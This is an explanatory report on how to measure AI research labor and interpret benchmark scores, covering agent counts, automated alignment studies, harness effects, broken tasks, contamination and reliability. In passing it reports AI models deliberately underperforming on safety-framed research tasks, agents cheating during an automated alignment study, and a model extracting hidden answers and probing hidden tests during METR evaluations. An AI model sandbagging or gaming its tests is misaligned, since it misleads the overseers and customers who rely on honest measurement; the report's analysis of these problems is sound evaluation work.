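| λ | Effective labor after doubling the staff | After hiring ten times the staff |
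|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 5.0 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times |

The formula is useful for comparing two sizes of the same team, but it doesn't mean that 100 researchers are only as good as ten. On Kokotajlo's figures, OpenAI lost 47% of its AGI safety staff, leaving 16 people. At λ = 0.5, this would reduce the team's effective labor by 27%, provided that the people who left were no better than those who stayed. The real loss was probably larger, because the team's leaders were among those who left.

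The result also depends on how researchers divide the work. With λ = 0.5, 16 people on one problem supply 4 units of effective labor, while four groups of four, each on a separate problem, supply 2 units each, or 8 in total. So when McAleese's technical count doubled, effective labor could have doubled if the newcomers had all gone to new problems, but would have grown by about 41% if they had all joined work on existing ones.

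The exponent comes from the economics of growth. In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones included it in a model of how research produces new technology, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. In a simplified version:

new ideas per year = N^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ (phi) describes whether that stock makes new ideas easier or harder to find. When the number of researchers and the stock of ideas both grow at steady rates, the model gives:

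growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of N ÷ (1 − φ)

If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 2%, two explanations fit exactly. Researchers may duplicate a lot of work (λ = 0.5, φ = 0), or they may duplicate none while ideas keep getting harder to find (λ = 1, φ = −1). Long-run growth data can't be used to distinguish them, so forecasters have to choose λ partly by judgment.

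Nobody appears to have measured λ for safety research, a field of perhaps a thousand people whose output is hard to count. A tenfold increase in staff would double output if λ is 0.3 and multiply it by 5 if λ is 0.7. In the short run λ is probably at the lower end of this range, because the field doesn't have enough senior researchers to supervise many new people at once.

### Why a running agent is not a researcher

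Anthropic reported that about 30,000 of its AI agents were running at a time in 2026. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task with tools such as a code editor. If that many ran around the clock all year, they would run for a total of 263 million hours. That equals the hours of 146,000 people working 1,800 hours each, though Anthropic did not gain the equivalent of 146,000 researchers.

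One engineer can start dozens of agents on a single job, and most of them may be running tests, sorting data or trying variations of the same fix. The number running at once measures how heavily staff use the software. To estimate research labor, an analyst would need to know what share of the agents did research, how often they succeeded, and how much time people spent setting up and checking their work.

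Human review can limit the whole process. Before the April freeze, Anthropic's automated monitors were flagging flawed training environments, but a person had to rule on each flag, and the problems arrived faster than staff could handle them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags. More monitoring agents would have produced more flags for the same reviewers.

Duplication may be worse among agents than among people, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to have the same ideas. Even at λ = 0.5, going from 300 agents to 30,000 would multiply effective labor by 10, not 100. An agent may also work less well on safety than on other research. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and 16% on matched tasks framed as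 capability research.

### Automated alignment researchers

A better way to measure agents' labor is to give them a whole research task and score the result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) did this for ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

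For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel until their scores stopped improving or 48 hours had passed. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents shared their code and scores so that each could build on the others' work.

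Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 60 to 90 out of 100 closes 75% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these percentages across benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark score does not improve. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, while an ordinary average would be 53%.

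Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitoring program read their code before each run. Some agents still cheated, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, for example when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance.

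The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The methods selected for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehavior in almost all the simulated conversations that Chen and colleagues used as a final check. In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. That version came close to the released model's scores, though only on these ten failures.

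For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's summary of the study highlighted deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

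Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing the scores and could not revise them, while the agents could try again after every result. This difference is especially important because a good idea scores zero if it slightly worsens one benchmark, and someone who sees that result may be able to fix the idea in an afternoon. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

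They also warn that each agent result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest score would still be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For the best of about four human ideas per failure, the expected gap is about one standard deviation. The tests on unseen benchmarks and larger models show that the agents' improvements were real, but they don't show how large the agents' lead would be over people who could revise their work.

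An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the earlier literature survey or the chips the agents used for training. One person working for eight hours would cost $1,200. For this kind of task, a few hundred dollars' worth of agent time can replace a good deal of human trial and error.

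Chen and colleagues also ran 30 searches that started from a human idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas did not improve the results. The agents in both groups had read the same human-written literature, so the comparison only tests whether they needed a person to choose their starting point.

The study also gives no figure for how many agents equal one researcher. People chose the failures and the benchmarks, and built the system that kept the agents from cheating. Chen and colleagues propose that people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, makes a stronger claim. It gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and stated without qualification that the agents "outperform human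 researchers". Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study has two titles. The one on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), adds "reliably" and omits the restriction to "well-characterized" failures.

The restriction matters because agents can only improve a score that someone has already defined. Much of alignment research, such as judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe to use, has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents doing such work can make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. These errors could make a developer confident in a model that is not aligned, in which case the agents' effective labor would be negative, however many hours they had worked.

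## The test conditions behind a benchmark score

Most public claims about what AI models can do rest on benchmark scores. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score that spread widely was 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI-3. On the same day, the organization behind the test also published a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same tasks. Both numbers are correct. A score describes a model working with a particular harness, budget, set of tasks and scoring rule, and changing any of these can change the result.

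### Two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's results in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra had to decide what to write in its notes for later moves. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it replaced older material with a summary when a conversation grew long, which is called compaction.

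ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. These are four of them, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
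| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

The two widely quoted scores come from different reasoning effort settings as well as different harnesses, with 62.7% at max and 99.9% at high. Switching harness multiplies the score by about 1.6 at max but by 5.6 at low, so no single factor converts scores between the two harnesses. ARC Prize also runs each test only once, which may be why Astra did worse in the Standard harness with a little reasoning than with none.

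*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains why memory matters so much in these games. After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

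ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every model the same conditions and that a system with general intelligence should be able to cope with them. OpenAI answers that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them that way, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests a product nobody uses. An identical harness can still handicap one developer's models more than another's.

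ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. There is good evidence for this distinction. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it played in a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The harness's builders had put their own understanding of the game into it.

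By Chollet's test, the Provider Adapter is legitimate, and its score is the better guide for a customer who will use Astra with those features on. The Standard score is better for comparing developers, though it may understate the performance of models that depend on retained reasoning. A reader can't compare a score from one harness with a score from the other. Many reports did this when they compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made this comparison itself. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

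Harness effects also occur in programming benchmarks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with their harness. Its developer had reported 57.6% with a different one.

### What the percentage counts

A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 takes more than finishing every game. The scoring rule compares the number of moves a model makes on each level with a human baseline:

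level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline for a level is 10 moves and a model completes it in 20, the model scores 25% for that level. A model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of moves would score 25% overall, but 100% under a rule that counted only finished levels.

ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. That is a completion rate, so it is misleading to compare it with Astra's 62.7%, which is an efficiency score. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games by that measure.

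The score also depends on the human baseline. The Decoder reported at launch that the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's post on Astra instead uses the median among players who completed the level. Suppose the second-best player needs 10 moves and the median player needs 14. A model that takes 14 moves scores 51% against the second-best player and 100% against the median. Astra at max effort in the Provider Adapter needed fewer moves than the median player on 96% of levels.

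### One attempt or many

A developer can let a model try each task once, or several times. Pass@1 is the share of tasks it solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has an independent chance p of success, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. That higher rate is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. A program can check a formal mathematical proof, so a mathematician can keep running the model until a proof passes. A company that asks for five market forecasts has no such check, and if it picks one at random, its chance of a correct forecast is only 30%.

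Some developers instead use another program or a vote among the answers to choose the best attempt, and submit only that one. The success rate then depends on how often this method picks a correct answer. If it does so 60% of the time when at least one of the five attempts is correct, the success rate is 0.6 × 83%, or about 50%.

Repeated attempts also tend to help less than the formula predicts, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. The model solved six problems, or 13%, in each run. If it had had an independent 13% chance of solving each problem in each run, it should have solved about 23% of them at least once. It solved eight, or 17%, because its two sets of six had four problems in common. One run used the web app with web search and the other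 used Epoch AI's own harness, so the conditions weren't identical.

A reader who has only a pass@k figure can still set limits on the single-attempt rate. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's launch figures for Astra included 99.2% within four attempts on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what compiled software does. If attempts at a given task are independent, the average single-attempt success rate must be between 70% and 99.2%. That range includes both a tool that needs checking every time and one that almost never fails.

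Cost belongs beside any score that allows retries. If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is:

(c + v) ÷ p

If each attempt costs $2 to run and takes $10 of someone's time to check, a 30% success rate brings the cost per success to $40, most of it for checking.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set a budget in advance, allowing each of five AI systems up to $300 per problem on 68 unsolved mathematical problems. They required proofs that a computer could check. Astra scored 3% by solving two problems, and the other four systems solved none. At full budget, Astra's run would have cost $20,400, or $10,200 per solved problem. Adamczewski and Bloom chose this design because announcements of AI solving famous problems often leave out the failures, the number of attempts and the cost.

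Published budget rules aren't always followed. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's published runs cost more. More reasoning didn't necessarily raise the cost, either. In the Standard harness, Astra's best score came from its cheapest run, perhaps because a model that figures out a game finishes it sooner.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair real software. Its 500 tasks come from problems that programmers reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the old code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI helped make this set in 2024 by cleaning up the original SWE-bench, and withdrew its support in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

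OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests checked for details missing from the bug report. In one task, the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a working repair that used any other name failed. Another task described one bug, but its tests covered three.

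The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks could be solved only by luck or prior knowledge, the highest score possible without either would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. An audit that starts from failures will also mostly find errors that lower scores. Finding tests that accept bad repairs requires checking the tasks that models passed.

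OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that recommendation as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents then investigated, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 of them broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

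Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores. For 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers' most common choice of main problem was weak tests, which can pass an incomplete repair. The agents put the share at 4.1%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models copied the answers from the projects' own revision histories. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

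The only reliable way to correct a score for broken tasks is to score the models again on tasks that reviewers have found sound. Dividing the score by the share of sound tasks does not work. On SWE-bench Pro, the leading score was 80.3% and 70% of the tasks were sound, so division gives 115%. Models must have passed many broken tasks, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

The June 2026 update in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that OpenAI funded. Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338. A wrong answer key mostly lowers scores, because a model rarely arrives at the same wrong number by accident. Removing bad problems therefore raises a model's percentage even if it solves no additional problems. A model that had solved 30 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest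 group, would go from 60% to 70% if all 30 were among the 43 that remained.

The change in the test therefore explains part of the apparent progress between the two versions, but a rough estimate of its largest possible effect shows that it can't explain most of it. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 early in 2026 and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version. If the earlier figure comes from the old version, Opus 4.5 solved at most four problems. Even with credit for all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored only about 39%.

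Earlier reviewers of these benchmarks had expected far fewer errors. Brand and Denain estimated the error rate of SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. A low published error rate may mostly reflect limited checking.

### Contamination

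A model can also score well because the test questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination. Contamination is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because its tasks come from public code that developers use to train models.

OpenAI looked for contamination by giving GPT-5 each task with its reference repair and 15 turns to get a second model to reveal details it shouldn't know. Another model judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, recited details of the task and the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a short hint.

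If a model can recite text from a benchmark, it has seen that text before, but the recitation doesn't show how many points the exposure added to its score. A rough estimate comes from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Failure to recite is weaker evidence that a model wasn't exposed, because practice on a problem can help a model that can't repeat the text.

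Another way to detect contamination is to withhold some tasks. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used to test GPT-5 Pro, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20 and their solutions. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28, that would be a warning sign. ARC Prize similarly compares scores on its public games with scores on a "semi-private" set, which it shows to developers' systems only during testing. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on them, with 13.3% against 7.8% on the semi-private set. The gap could be a sign of exposure, but it is within the 15-point difference that ARC Prize tolerates when it verifies outside submissions.

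A developer may train a model on thousands of puzzles that resemble a benchmark's hidden ones without seeing the hidden ones themselves. Secrecy can't detect this, but a parallel test, with new tasks that call for the same skills, can. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model scored 30.2%, up from the previous record of 7.8%. The researcher Guanghan Ning then tried it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unusual way.

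Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre. His test can't identify the training data, and Witness may reward different skills. A lower score on a new test may only mean that the new test is harder, so it is more useful to compare gains between models. Suppose an older model scores 40% on a famous benchmark and 35% on a fresh one, while its successor scores 80% and 50%. The successor gained 40 points on the famous test and 15 on the fresh one. The 25-point difference is a rough estimate of how much of the gain is specific to the famous test, and its accuracy depends on how well the two tests match.

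### Applying a score to a deployment

The model a customer can buy isn't always the one that produced the published score. In an early example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's test, while OpenAI's announcement had included a figure of at least 25%. A commenter involved in Epoch AI's test wrote under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the public almost certainly had no way to get the higher performance. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 scores from an internal version of the model. The Next Web reports that after Astra's launch OpenAI replaced a comparison score for GPT-5.6 Sol with one from a reasoning level it doesn't sell.

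A released model can also have restrictions that the tested one lacked. Developers may measure hacking skills with safety filters off and sell a version that refuses such requests. For a security company that gets the filtered version, the access factor for that work is close to zero, however high the score. Access can also depend on timing. On launch day, only a limited set of organizations could use Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

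Anyone applying a benchmark score to their own work needs to know the exact model version and its restrictions, the tools and memory it had, and the number of attempts and spending limit per task. FrontierMath, for example, lets models run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. An employer whose security rules forbid running code, or whose budget covers a tenth of those tokens, should expect a lower success rate on similar problems.

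Even with all of that matched, the kind of task can differ. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was eight times Sol's in the same harness, yet at launch the two models tied on Artificial Analysis' general index, as The Next Web reports. For programming, Brand and Denain give the mix of tasks in SWE-bench Verified by how long a skilled engineer would need. That makes a correction possible for a company that knows its own mix. The success rates and the company's mix here are invented:

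| Time an engineer needs | Model's success rate | Share of SWE-bench Verified | Share of the company's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 90% | 39% | 10% |
| 15 minutes to an hour | 80% | 52% | 30% |
| Over an hour | 40% | 9% | 60% |
| Overall success rate | | 80% | 57% |

The same model that solves 80% of the benchmark would solve an estimated 57% of the company's tasks. Even that estimate is generous, because nearly half of the benchmark comes from Django, a popular web framework that appears often in models' training data, while the company's code is private. The benchmark also counts a repair as a success if it passes the tests, even if the project's maintainers would reject it.

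The company could check the estimate by running the model on 50 of its own finished tasks, with the tools and budget its staff would have. If the true success rate is 57%, the result will usually fall within about 14 points of that. A trial of this size could show that the published 80% is too high for the company's work, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 57% from 65%.

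## Reliability and acceptance of AI work

A company that tries a model on 50 finished tasks learns how often it succeeds at the company's kind of work, but may still not know whether the model can be left alone with a task or whether the staff who need the work would accept the result. Each question needs its own conversion factor. The reliability factor accounts for the difference between succeeding sometimes and succeeding dependably. The acceptance factor converts the share of work that passes an automatic check into the share that the person who needs it would use.

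### How METR fits a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, publishes the best-known estimates. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%:

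p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On its older set of tasks, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. A user who needs 80% success therefore has to give the model tasks less than a tenth as long. The two values also determine b. At 80% success, (27 ÷ 289)ᵇ has to equal 0.25, so b is about 0.585. With that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.5. The same curve gives a length for any other success rate:

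| Success rate | Time a skilled person needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR's estimate |
| 90% | about 7 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 95% | about 2 minutes | Extrapolation |
| 99% | about 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last row shows why the extrapolation shouldn't be taken literally. The formula assumes that length explains all the failures and that success approaches 100% as tasks get shorter. A model that sometimes misreads instructions, even on short tasks, may have no 99% horizon. The same model may also never fail at one kind of ten-minute task. The safer conclusion is that the horizon shrinks very quickly as the required success rate rises, and that a 50% horizon gives little idea of what a model can do unsupervised.

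The hours in a 50% time horizon are how long tasks take humans, and the model may need far less time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can keep running.

### Three horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three very different time horizons from one set of runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what was in the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

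| How METR counts the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success puts the result far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, which do the most to determine the far end of the curve.

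The standard method's figure of 11.3 hours may understate what the model can do, because the model might have solved some tasks honestly if the loopholes it used had been closed. That figure is still the most useful of the three for someone deciding whether to give the model a job, because a customer who asks for working software has no use for a program that only fools the tests. METR also thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ in a customer's own setup.

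METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

### Succeeding every time

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance that all k runs succeed = pᵏ

A model that succeeds on 90% of runs will succeed on all ten of ten runs only 35% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a job with ten steps that all have to go right. To finish that job nine times in ten, a model needs a success rate of about 99% on each step.

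Researchers write this all-runs measure as pass^k, which looks confusingly like pass@k, the chance of at least one success. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the results were:

| Model family | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 80% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 0% |
| Opus | 68% | 24% |

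Opus goes from last place to first. On these figures, someone who can check each answer and try again would choose Grok, while a bank that wants to run the same task every night without supervision would choose Opus.

The results also show that applying pᵏ to an average can mislead. Opus passed both of two attempts at a task about 33% of the time. At that rate, it would pass all eight attempts about 1% of the time if all 25 tasks were equally hard. The actual figure was 24%, because Opus passed six tasks every time and never passed another eight. The formula holds for repeated attempts at one task under fixed conditions, so a user should estimate p separately for each kind of task.

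Even eight passes out of eight is only modest evidence of high reliability. A model with a true success rate of 90% on a task would pass all eight times 43% of the time. Ruling out a rate below 90% with 95% confidence takes 29 successes in a row, and ruling out a rate below 99% takes 299. Few published tests repeat a task that often, so users mostly have to establish high reliability through experience.

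A stable average score can hide a lot of inconsistency on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the open model GLM-5.1 five times on the same 32 programming scenarios. The model's overall quality score averaged 67 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. But only 15 scenarios passed in all five runs. One failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

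*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, found a similar gap in another model from the same family. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 54% at least once in three attempts and 31% all three times. On another group, 11 of 13 agents got no task right three times in a row.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts, drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear safety. Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it is run again. Robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognize when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad the consequences are when it does. The conference version measures these with twelve metrics on 15 models and two benchmarks. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the researchers report that, across 14 models, nearly two years of rapid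 progress in capability brought only modest gains in reliability.

Predictability may matter most to an employer. An agent that fails a fifth of its tasks is quite useful if it flags the ones it will probably get wrong, since a person can take those over. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* separates two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is whether an agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy on average, and it has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident on tasks it will solve than on tasks it won't, and its trends are mixed. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every task has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help the employer decide which work to check.

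### Would the maintainer merge it?

Maintainers, the people who run an open-source project, decide whether to merge a patch, or proposed change, into its code. They may reject a patch even if it passes every test. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches written by AI.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. They reviewed 296 patches written by five models, ranging in age from a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed its automatic tests. The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

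METR also slipped in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards change, so even good patches fail some of the time. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for each model by the human one:

normalized acceptance = share of tasks with an accepted AI patch ÷ 0.68

A model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks would have an adjusted score of 50%. The automatic score doesn't need this adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

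On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automatic score, or 24 points below after normalization. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and produced a patch the maintainers would merge on about 23%, or 33% after normalization. The conversion factor from passing the tests to acceptance is therefore about 0.4 for someone who needs a patch merged as it stands, and nearly 0.6 for someone comparing the models with people whose work goes through the same noisy review.

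The normalization adds uncertainty that METR's error margins leave out. A rate of 68% from 47 patches could easily be 13 points too high or too low, which would put the normalized gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it's unclear whether the project or the reviewer is stricter.

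Maintainers' style preferences don't explain the whole gap. Some patches broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automatic scores.

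METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check of 27 tasks, maintainers found one where the tests had wrongly failed a patch. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many more faulty tests among the tasks that models tend to fail, so METR may have counted some acceptable patches as rejected.

The agents had one attempt at each task. A human contributor whose patch has a clumsy function name can fix it after a reviewer's comment and get the patch merged, but METR counted the equivalent AI patch as a failure. Better instructions might also have led the agents to follow each project's conventions. METR therefore claims that a benchmark score, read at face value, overstates how useful an agent is without more prompting or human feedback, but not that the models lack the ability to write acceptable patches.

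The maintainers also couldn't run their usual automatic checks during the review, which hurt the agents, but METR told them to ignore their projects' rules about including new tests, which helped the agents.

The time horizon is also shorter when success means acceptance by maintainers. METR fitted a curve to these results and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon at about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions, compared with about 50 minutes by the automatic tests. Both values are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but of its time-horizon findings, METR is most confident in the large difference between them.

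### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index applies the acceptance standard to work other than programming. It consists of 240 projects that 358 freelancers completed, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

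| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for these rates. With 240 projects, sampling error alone would give Fable 5 a range of about 11% to 20%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore probably real, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 could be due to chance.

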